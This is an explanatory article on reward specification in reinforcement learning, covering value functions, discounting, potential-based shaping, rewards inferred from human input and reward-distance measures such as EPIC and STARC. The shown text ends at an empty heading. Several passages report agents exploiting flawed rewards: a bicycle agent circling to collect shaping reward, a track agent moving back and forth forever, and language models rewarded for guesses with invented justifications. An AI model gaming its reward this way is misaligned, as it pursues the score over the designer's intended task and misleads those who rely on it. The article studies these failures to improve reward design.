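# Reward specification in reinforcement learning: how reward functions determine policies, and how human input to them introduces error

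## What is a reward function, and how does it produce a policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. The program is called the agent, and everything it cannot change at will is its environment. For a program that controls a robot, the environment includes the robot's motors and joints. At each step the agent observes the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many steps, a learning algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour toward actions that led to higher total reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play backgammon, chess and Go, cool data centres and fine-tune language models.

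The agent receives a score for its behaviour and is never shown the right answer. Much of the method's appeal is that a designer does not need to know how to do the task. A chess program, for example, can learn from wins and losses alone. But the reward function, the rule that produces the score, must then describe the whole task. Reward specification means writing that rule, or getting it from people in some other way, so that the highest-scoring behaviour is the one somebody wanted.

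### The Markov decision process

Theorists describe this setting with a model from 1950s operations research, the Markov decision process. It has a set of possible environment states and a set of actions the agent can take. The environment dynamics, written P(s′|s,a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. The reward function R(s,a,s′) assigns a number to each such step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. "Markov" means that a state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. In chess, the position on the board nearly meets this requirement. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox applies the same model to a language model, with the prompt and any earlier text as the observation and the language model's response as the action.

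A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is written π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Training changes only the policy and no other part of the model.

A small example shows how these parts interact. From its starting position, an agent can take a near exit, which takes one step, gives a reward of x and ends the episode. It can also walk four steps to a goal, which gives a reward of 10 on the fourth step and nothing on the first three. Every action succeeds with certainty, and the only decision is which route to take at the start.

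### From rewards to values

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards along one course of events with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the near exit gives a return of x, and the walk gives 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

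Since policies and environments may both involve chance, the useful quantity is the average. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward. Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a) · (R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)), summed over all actions a and next states s′

The value of a state is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the policy's choice of action and the environment's randomness. If the agent in the example chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin, the value of the starting state is the average of x and 7.29.

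To find the best policy rather than to score a given one, replace the average over actions with a maximum:

V⋆(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of Σ P(s′|s,a) · (R(s,a,s′) + γV⋆(s′)), summed over next states s′

An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action that attains this maximum. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) states the standard result that at least one policy without randomness is optimal from every state at once. Other policies may also be optimal. In the example, when x is exactly 7.29, exiting, walking and any random choice between them are all optimal.

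One way to solve the equation is to guess 0 for every state and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The first pass assigns 10 to the last state before the goal. The second assigns 9 to the state before that, because the 10 is one step away, and the third assigns 8.1 to the state next to the start. On the fourth pass, continuing to the goal is worth 7.29 from the start, so the agent takes the near exit only if x exceeds 7.29. Chi and colleagues show that, in general, each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the number of passes needed grows with 1/(1 − γ). This quantity, the "effective horizon", is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 2 steps at γ = 0.5.

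The policy depends on the dynamics as well as the reward function, because both appear in the same equation. Suppose the third step of the walk has a one-in-five chance of dropping the agent into a pit, which ends the episode with no reward. The walk is then worth 0.8 × 7.29, or about 5.83, so an exit with a reward of 6 becomes the better choice even though the rewards haven't changed.

In practice, the optimal policy usually can't be computed exactly, because the agent doesn't know the dynamics and there are far too many states to list. Algorithms instead estimate values from samples of experience, or adjust the policy directly toward actions that preceded high returns. Both approaches produce an approximation, so a trained agent may fall short of the policy that is optimal under its reward function.

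### Value as visit counts times rewards

There is a second way to write a policy's value, and it makes the role of the reward function easier to see. Follow a policy from the start and count how often it takes each action in each state, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ instead of 1. Call the expected total the discounted visit count, d(s,a). Then

V = Σ d(s,a) · R(s,a), summed over all states and actions

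where R(s,a) is the reward for taking a in s, averaged over the next states. For the walk, the four steps have counts 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 10. Multiply and add, and the answer is again 7.29. Many papers first multiply the counts by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1 and form a probability distribution, the occupancy measure. In that form, as *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes it, expected return is the average reward under the distribution, divided by 1 − γ.

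A policy's visit counts depend on the policy, the dynamics, the discount and the starting point, but not on the rewards, so the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Doubling all the rewards doubles the value, and if two reward functions are added together, the policy's value is the sum of its values under each. If a mistake in the code makes the reward for one action too high by an amount e, the policy's value is too high by e times its visit count for that action, which is zero if the policy never takes it.

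The optimal policy, by contrast, changes abruptly. In the example, raising x from 0 to 7 leaves the optimal policy the same, but raising it from 7.28 to 7.30 makes the agent abandon the walk. A small error in the reward can therefore change the optimal policy when a much larger one would not, depending on how close the competing policies are in expected return.

*AutoQD* (2025), a paper on finding varied behaviours, cites the standard result that policies and occupancy measures match one to one when the agent can observe the full state. Two different policies therefore produce different visit counts, but a reward function can only weight those counts and add them up. The reward hypothesis, which is disputed, is that every goal can be expressed in this form.

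### The discount is part of the specification

Now leave the rewards of the example alone and lower γ to 0.5.

| Steps left to the goal | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the start) | 7.29 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

With the lower discount factor, the threshold for the near exit falls from 7.29 to 1.25. If the exit gives a reward of 3, an agent with the higher discount factor should walk past it and an agent with the lower one should take it, even though the environment and reward function are the same. A reward function therefore does not fully describe a task without a discount factor. According to Knox, the two together rank all policies by expected return for a given distribution of starting states.

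A change in the discount factor can be offset, but only by changing the rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that for any reward function and discount factor, and any other discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second reward function that gives the same optimal policies and optimal values under the other discount factor. In the example, at γ = 0.5, rewards of 3.24, 3.6, 4 and then 10 along the walk restore all four values in the middle column, and therefore the old threshold. Someone who saw those rewards without knowing γ would probably misjudge what the designer wanted, because they look nothing like "10 for reaching the goal".

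Ideally, the task determines the discount factor γ. But according to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people now tune γ because agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably when it is below 1, even when the objective involves no discounting. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that practitioners often discount in episodic tasks, where the sum of rewards is finite without discounting.

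A specification tolerates more tuning when the target policy outperforms the alternatives by a wider margin. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) treats the discount factor γ as a fixed part of the environment and examines how far it could be lowered before the target policy stopped being optimal. If the near exit gives a reward of 3, walking to the far exit remains optimal until γ falls to about 0.67. If the near exit gives 7, the walk remains optimal only until γ falls to about 0.89, so an engineer who lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.88 to stabilize training changes which policy is optimal without changing any rewards.

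A higher discount factor is not always the safer choice, either. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes small tasks in which the agent has limited time and the performance measure is separate from the discounted objective. One task requires a small loss now for a large gain later, and high discount factors do better on it. Another has a large object far away and a small one nearby. With a high discount factor, the agent takes a longer route by going to the large object first, while with a low one it goes to the small object first and has time to collect everything. The best discount factor varied by task and could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out a more basic problem than tuning, which is that nobody had established that a fixed discount is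 a suitable model of human preferences.

### Three things that go by the name of reward

Informally, "reward" can mean the designer's goal, the function in the code, or the number that the learning algorithm receives at a given step. Much of reward specification concerns the differences between these three.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish a task from the reward function used to express it. In their example, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a reward function, perhaps also choosing γ, to get a learning agent, Bob, to do it. Alice may know far more about the task than Bob can perceive. The intended reward is the function that would correctly capture what she wants, if she could write it down, and the proxy reward is the one she uses in training.

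An experiment by Booth, Knox and colleagues in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) illustrates how easily a reward function can produce a policy that doesn't match the intended task. They asked 30 expert practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The stated goal was to keep the agent fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The experts chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. A simple correct answer is 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise, yet 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose optimal policy departed significantly from the task.

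The researchers traced part of the problem to a misunderstanding of what a reward is. Experts tended to score each state and action by how good it looked on its own, but the algorithm adds up the scores over time. For example, an expert might reward being hungry but not thirsty because the agent can then eat. If that reward is at least as high as the reward for being fed, the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking. The study covered one toy environment and a small group of people, so the 53% is not a reliable estimate for experts in general. Still, real tasks offer more room for the same mistake.

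Knox recommends designing rewards so that the return has a plain meaning. If the agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, with no discounting, the return is minus the number of steps taken, so the agent's task is to reach the goal quickly. If it receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. If it receives 1 for every move toward the goal, the return is the number of such moves, so the agent's task is to make as many as possible, whether or not it reaches the goal.

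The reward that reaches the learning algorithm can differ from the one the code appears to specify. Training software often clips rewards to a narrow range. Knox lists clipping among the traps for designers, with the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If both are clipped to the range from −1 to 1, the penalty for a collision is only as large as the reward for arriving. A faulty sensor, or a person who presses the feedback button a second too late, causes the same kind of mismatch.

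### Two jobs for one number

Designers also use the reward for two purposes. It defines the task by ranking policies, and it guides learning by giving the algorithm feedback before the agent has ever succeeded. Abel and colleagues, who credit the distinction to earlier work by Sorg, compare this guidance to bread crumbs.

The reward's two jobs, defining the task and guiding learning, conflict because the most faithful rewards are often the sparsest. If the walk in the example took 20 steps, and at each step one of two actions continued it while the other ended the episode with no reward, an agent acting at random would reach the goal about once in a million attempts. The reward would define the task correctly, but the agent would learn practically nothing from it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called shaping, which can change the task unless the added rewards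 take a particular form.

In practice a single function usually does both jobs, and designers adjust it until the trained agent looks right. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The result can fit the training set-up better than the task. In the same grid world, the researchers ranked thousands of reward functions by how well agents trained on them kept themselves fed. Rankings made with different discount factors, learning rates or algorithms were largely uncorrelated, and some functions did badly at γ = 0.99 but well at γ = 0.8. A reward function may therefore work only with the settings its designer happened to use. The rankings do not show that the optimal policy changed each time, because the scores accumulated over the whole of training and so mix how fast an agent learned with what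 it finally learned to do.

Knox advises designers to write an aligned reward function first, without any shaping, and to keep any guidance they add in a separate function. They can then at least plot both totals and notice when the guidance total rises but the task score does not. This practice seems to be rare. Knox and his co-authors examined in full eight autonomous driving papers that used shaping, and none described its shaping rewards separately from its true ones.

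### How people's input enters a reward

Even experts struggle to write four numbers for a grid world, which helps explain why designers look for other sources of reward. A household robot's reward function would need numbers for a scuffed wall and a dropped fork, and neither has an obvious one. Writing a reward function also takes expertise that most users lack, while almost anyone can demonstrate a task or say which of two attempts was better. For a chatbot's reply, there is no natural formula to start from, and Knox's slide on language models has three question marks where his other examples list a reward.

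User input is anything a person supplies that changes the reward an agent trains on. It can enter in three ways, which the example of the near exit and the far goal can illustrate. Suppose the code gives a reward of 8 for the exit, with γ = 0.9. The agent exits because 8 is more than the goal's discounted value of 7.29, but the user wanted it to go to the goal.

The user can add to the written reward without changing it, for instance by pressing a button that subtracts 1 whenever the agent leaves early. Leaving early is then worth 7, less than the 7.29 for the walk, so the walk becomes the better choice. But if the user remembers to press the button only half the time, the average penalty is 0.5, and leaving early is still better, at 7.5.

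Alternatively, the system can infer the reward from what the user does, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The user walks to the goal, and an algorithm looks for reward functions that would make this the best course. If the algorithm assumes that the user maximises return with γ = 0.9, it can conclude from one walk only that the goal is worth at least 1.37 times as much as the exit. If the user in fact discounts at 0.95, the walk shows only that the ratio is at least about 1.17, so the algorithm's lower bound is too high. A written reward function is also evidence of intent. In inverse reward design, the algorithm treats it as a clue to the true goal and not as the definition of that goal. Booth and colleagues find this approach well suited to how experts work.

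Finally, the user's judgements or instructions can replace the reward. The user watches recordings of both routes and says that the walk is better, or writes a sentence saying so, and the policy is then trained to satisfy that judgement. Often a neural network, called a reward model, learns to predict such judgements and assigns scores. Some methods skip that step and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. Either way, the 8 and the 10 are no longer part of the specification, and no written function remains to correct a careless or mistaken judgement.

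The border between inferring and replacing is not sharp, since many papers also treat a comparison as evidence about a hidden reward. The practical difference is what the person is doing. Someone who gives a demonstration is pursuing a task, so the algorithm needs a theory of how people pursue tasks. Ratings are judgements of an agent's output, so their quality depends on how well the person can judge, including when a bad result looks good.

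## Which changes to a reward change the behaviour?

In the example of the near exit and the far goal, the best route changes only when the exit's reward passes 7.29. In general, an optimal policy stays optimal as the reward changes, until the change passes a threshold and another policy becomes better.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, found one such threshold in a 25-square teaching example. The goal gives 10, either of two pits gives −10 and ends the episode, every other step gives −0.1, and γ is 0.95. When Jueng raised the reward for the pits, the optimal policy still led to the goal until that reward passed 7.774. Raising it by 15 points, from −10 to 5, leaves the best route unchanged, but raising it by 0.01 at the threshold sends the agent into a pit. The threshold is calculated in the same way as for the near exit. After three steps, an agent can be one step from a pit and five from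 the goal. From there, the goal is worth 0.95⁴ × 10, or 8.145, minus 0.371 in discounted step penalties, which leaves 7.774.

The agents that Jueng trained did not follow this threshold. With the pits at 5, they ended in a pit in all ten runs, although the goal was still worth more. The pits are closer to the start, and falling into one ends the episode before the agent can find the goal. With the pits at 20, the agents again ended in a pit in all ten runs, but this was now the optimal policy. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, and Jueng at first mistook the failure to explore for reward hacking. Distinguishing bad learning from a bad reward requires calculating the optimal policy.

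### Regions of reward functions

A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so the condition for one policy to beat another is a linear inequality. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, write out these inequalities for any given policy. Together they define a flat-sided region containing the reward functions for which that policy is optimal. The regions for different policies fill the space of possible reward functions, so changing the reward function changes the optimal policy only if it crosses a boundary between two regions. If the exit's reward x and the goal's reward g can both vary, the boundary is the line x = 0.729g.

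A designer who expects small errors should therefore choose a reward function away from the boundary of its region. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) looks for reward functions in the interior, with a margin on every side.

The value of the best policy changes continuously with the reward, although the policy itself can change abruptly. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) restates the standard bound that if no single reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9. At a wall, where the best policy changes, the two competing policies have equal value. An agent that switches because x rose from 7.28 to 7.30 loses only 0.01 under the old reward. It could lose far more under the intended reward, because the designer may care a great deal which route the agent takes.

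Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a common training technique, removes the jump. It adds a bonus to the reward for keeping choices random, so the agent takes better actions more often instead of always taking the best one. In the example, with a bonus of weight 1, the probability of exiting is 1/(1 + e^(7.29 − x)). Raising x from 7.28 to 7.30 moves that probability from 49.75% to 50.25%. But when x is 5, the agent still exits about 9% of the time, even though walking is clearly better.

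### Scaling and potential-based shaping

Some changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy the same, wherever the function lies in its region. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, for example, multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But it can change the behaviour of an agent trained with an entropy bonus of fixed size. In the case just described, multiplying the rewards by 10 reduces the 9% chance of exiting to almost nothing.

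Potential-based shaping changes the rewards much more visibly. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Suppose the four states of the walk have potentials of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and both endings have a potential of 0.

| Step of the walk | Original reward | Added reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 | 1.6 |
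| 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 2 |

The threshold for x is still 7.29, although the new rewards look like those of a different task, with most of the prize for reaching the goal gone. The discounted sum is now 1.6 + 1.26 + 0.972 + 1.458 = 5.29, exactly 2 less than before, and the near exit gives x − 2, also 2 less.

To see why this always works, write out the discounted sum of the added rewards over T steps:

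(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does every later term except the last, so these terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, it is zero because the final state has a potential of 0. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

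### How the bicycle led to a theorem

Shaping without this structure can fail badly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, progress towards the goal earned the agent a reward, and riding the other way cost it nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it gained reward on one half of each circle and lost none on the other.

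Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use a short track to show how an added reward can change the best behaviour. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. A designer then adds 3 for every step forward. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip and can earn more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

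Such "bugs" were well known when Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case. To stop an agent from gaining reward by going round in circles, the added reward around every loop must sum to zero. Height on a hillside has this property, since a walker who returns to the same spot has climbed as much as they descended. The added reward for a step must therefore be the difference in "height", or potential, between two states. On Klassen's track, a potential that rises by 3 per state still adds 3 to a step forward but takes 3 from a step back, so the total reward for the round trip is −2, as it was before the shaping.

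The proof with discounting takes a few lines. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s,a) = average over s′ of [R(s,a,s′) + γ · max Q(s′,a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = average over s′ of [R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

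This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The shaped task's optimal action values are therefore the original ones minus Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward that isn't potential-based changes the optimal policy in some environment. Such an addition may still be harmless in a particular environment, as raising x from 0 to 7 was, but a designer who doesn't know the dynamics can't count on it. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result earlier, in 1975.

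The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because the agent then needs to look only one step ahead. In the example, with x below 7.29, potentials of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 reduce the reward for every step of the walk to 0 and the reward for exiting to x − 7.29, which is negative. But a designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train the agent, so in practice the designer has to guess. According to Brown University's slides, a bad guess can waste the agent's exploration. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that its usefulness depends on the agent's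 initial estimates and the task's own rewards. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed, but the potential-based terms tolerated changes of scale much better than ordinary shaping terms.

### A constant for every step

In an endless task, adding the same number c to every reward preserves the ranking of policies, as scaling by a positive number does, because every policy gains c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ). Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, note that this is a case of potential-based shaping, with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state.

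In a task that ends, the agent collects the constant only until the end, so policies that take longer collect more of it. If the near exit gives 5 and the walk is worth 7.29, the agent should walk. Charging 1 for every step lowers the value of the near exit, which takes one step, to 4. It lowers the value of the walk, which takes four steps, to about 3.85, because the discounted charges add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439. The agent therefore switches to the near exit, as it would for any charge above about 0.94 per step.

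A bonus has the opposite effect. If the agent could also stand still, a bonus of 2 per step would make standing still forever worth 20, compared with 14.17 for the walk.

The shaping theorem still holds, because it requires final states to have a potential of 0 and a constant potential breaks that condition. Formally, a finished episode stays in its final state forever with a reward of 0. If the penalty of 1 continued there, both routes would lose 10 in total and the agent would still walk. Shifting all rewards down to make them average zero therefore changes the task if episodes can end at different times.

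### The full class of harmless changes

Scaling and shaping do not exhaust the edits that preserve an optimal policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all of them for given dynamics and a given discount factor. A new reward function R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if someone can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state such that, for every state and action,

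average over s′ of [R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. "Same optimal policies" here means the same best actions in every state. The numbers Ψ become the optimal values under the new reward. They are free to be anything, so long as the old best actions attain them and all other actions fall short.

Many different rewards satisfy this condition. If the four states of the walk have the values 3, 1, 50 and 4, the condition requires step rewards of 2.1, −44, 46.4 and 4 and allows any exit reward below 3. With an exit reward of 2.9, the optimal policy is still to walk, as it is with step rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10 and an exit reward of 5. It would be hard to guess from the numbers that the two tasks have the same solution. Because such different rewards can produce the same optimal policy, there is a limit to what an algorithm can infer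 about a reward from watching an expert.

Moving reward between possible outcomes of the same action also leaves behaviour unchanged, provided the action's average reward stays the same. In the version of the walk whose third step ends in a pit one time in five, adding 1 to the reward for a safe crossing and subtracting 4 from the reward for a fall changes the average by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so no policy's value changes. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state.

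A change to the reward can preserve the best policy without preserving the whole ranking of policies. If the example also has a side door worth 3, raising the near exit from 0 to 7 keeps the walk in first place but moves the near exit from last place to second. An agent that never discovers the walk will then settle for the near exit instead of the side door. Training often stops short of the optimum, so the ranking below first place matters in practice. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites the result that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution.

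### Ties and unvisited states

Even an unedited reward function often doesn't determine a single policy, because ties between optimal actions are common. On an empty grid, moving right and then down is as good as moving down and then right. Which one the agent chooses depends on the learning algorithm, its starting estimates and chance, so Jueng had to count a trained agent's action as correct if it matched any of the optimal ones.

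Xu argues that some erratic behaviour in language models occurs because different responses earn the same reward. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, a sound derivation scores the same as a guess with an invented justification. A small extra term, such as a penalty for length, can then move the model from one to the other. The mathematics is sound for optimal policies, but Xu applies it mainly by reinterpreting other researchers' results. Language model training rarely gets close to an optimum, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

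The expected return from the start also doesn't determine what an optimal policy does in states it never reaches. If the exit gives 8, the best policy leaves at once, so its expected return is the same whatever it would have done halfway along the walk. A bad choice there would show only if someone later placed the agent on that path.

### The same reward under different dynamics

A change in the environment can also change which behaviour is best, as the pit on the walk did. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) illustrates this with a treadmill between two rooms. The upper room gives a reward of 10 and the lower room gives 1. An agent faster than the treadmill should go to the upper room, but a slower one can only collect the 1. A small change in the treadmill's speed therefore changes the best behaviour only if it crosses the agent's top speed.

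Two reward functions can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach states A, B and C. The user prefers them in that order, but the agent's reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and appears aligned. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

Positive scaling and potential-based shaping remain harmless under all dynamics. S′-redistribution does not, because it relies on the exact transition probabilities. In the example with the pit, if a repair reduces falls from one in five to one in twenty, the added rewards that used to average zero now average 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general result. For any true reward function and any two sets of dynamics, there is a second reward function that is equivalent to the first under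 the old dynamics but has any chosen average rewards under the new dynamics, for every state and action where the dynamics differ. Although the proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, the result means that good behaviour in a simulator is weak evidence about a reward function's effects outside it.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers who learn a reward function from data need to know how close it is to the true one. Subtracting one from the other, entry by entry, is misleading. Multiplying a reward function by 100 changes its values greatly but still ranks all policies in the same order. Two functions can also have almost identical values and rank policies in opposite order, as happens when the same reward function is multiplied by 0.001 and by −0.001.

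The usual alternative is to train an agent on the learned reward and see how it does. This is expensive, it confuses a bad reward with bad training, and it misses the conflict between A, C, B and A, B, C. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance that needs no training, called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + average of [γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

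where S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping has raised the reward for entering s′, it has lowered the reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, and the added terms cancel the two. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so scaling has no effect either.

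Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions in a three-by-three grid. Their optimal policies are the same if every move succeeds. If the floor is slippery, the optimal policies differ, because under one of the rewards it is worth taking a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which reflects a difference that training on a dry floor would not reveal.

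They also tested whether the distance predicts training results. An agent had to steer around a wall to a goal, first in the original maze and then in one with the wall moved. They learned reward functions by several methods and added Mirage, a function they designed to make the distance misleading. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does.

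| Reward function | EPIC distance, random sample | EPIC distance, mixed sample | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
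| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, learned rewards with a small distance also led to good returns. Mirage had a smaller distance than any of them when the sample came from random movement, which rarely reaches the trap, but an agent trained on it did about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward. Adding an expert's movements to the sample revealed the problem. No measure can detect an error in a part of the environment that the sample leaves out, and an optimising agent may go there.

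EPIC bounds regret, the return an agent loses by following the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. The regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, and K grows as the sample under-represents the steps that the optimal policies take. The bound is loose. At γ = 0.9 and K = 1, a distance of 0.01 still allows a regret of 1.6 times the typical reward.

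EPIC's standard form also does not account for the environment's dynamics, and it averages over steps that may be physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function can be very inaccurate on such steps, and introduces DARD, a measure that uses the environment's transition probabilities. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of samples that cover few of the possible steps.

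STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, goes further by fixing the environment and removing S′-redistribution as well. One version picks any policy, computes its values V, and replaces each reward with the average of R(s,a,s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over next states s′. It then divides the result by its size and measures the remaining difference. In the example, using the policy that always walks, every reward along the walk becomes 0 and the exit reward x becomes x − 7.29, with or without the shaping in the earlier table. The division leaves only the sign of x − 7.29, so exit rewards of 0 and 7 are at distance 0 from each other, while exit rewards of 7.28 and 7.30 are as far apart as two rewards can be.

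That last result may seem extreme for a switch that loses only 0.01 of reward, because STARC measures regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and here the whole gap is 0.01. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret in this sense. EPIC gives no such guarantee, since its bound grows with the size of the rewards, which shaping can inflate without changing the gap between the best and worst policies. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem because its guarantee does not cover all environments at once.

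In a comparison of 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the distances given by EPIC and DARD each had a correlation of 0.78 with actual regret, and those given by the comparable version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, STARC put the reward functions in the expected order, but it estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, which should be 0. Estimates in that setting are good enough to rank candidate rewards but too noisy to confirm that any one of them matches the true reward. All of these measures also need a true reward to compare against, which is usually unavailable outside a benchmark.

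## Can every goal be written as a reward?

A designer can write the intended reward only if some reward function expresses the goal. Richard Sutton, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed in 2004 that one always does. His reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines, is that pursuing any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising an expected total of rewards, where each reward is a scalar, or single number, that the agent receives. If the hypothesis is false, then for some goals, even the most carefully written reward will produce the wrong behaviour.

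*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts and memory to recover them, and many other rewards would require the same abilities. In a footnote, the paper distinguishes this claim from the similar-sounding reward hypothesis. The two differ because minimising hunger might be enough to make a squirrel intelligent even if no reward could express a goal such as fairness.

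### Tasks that no reward can express

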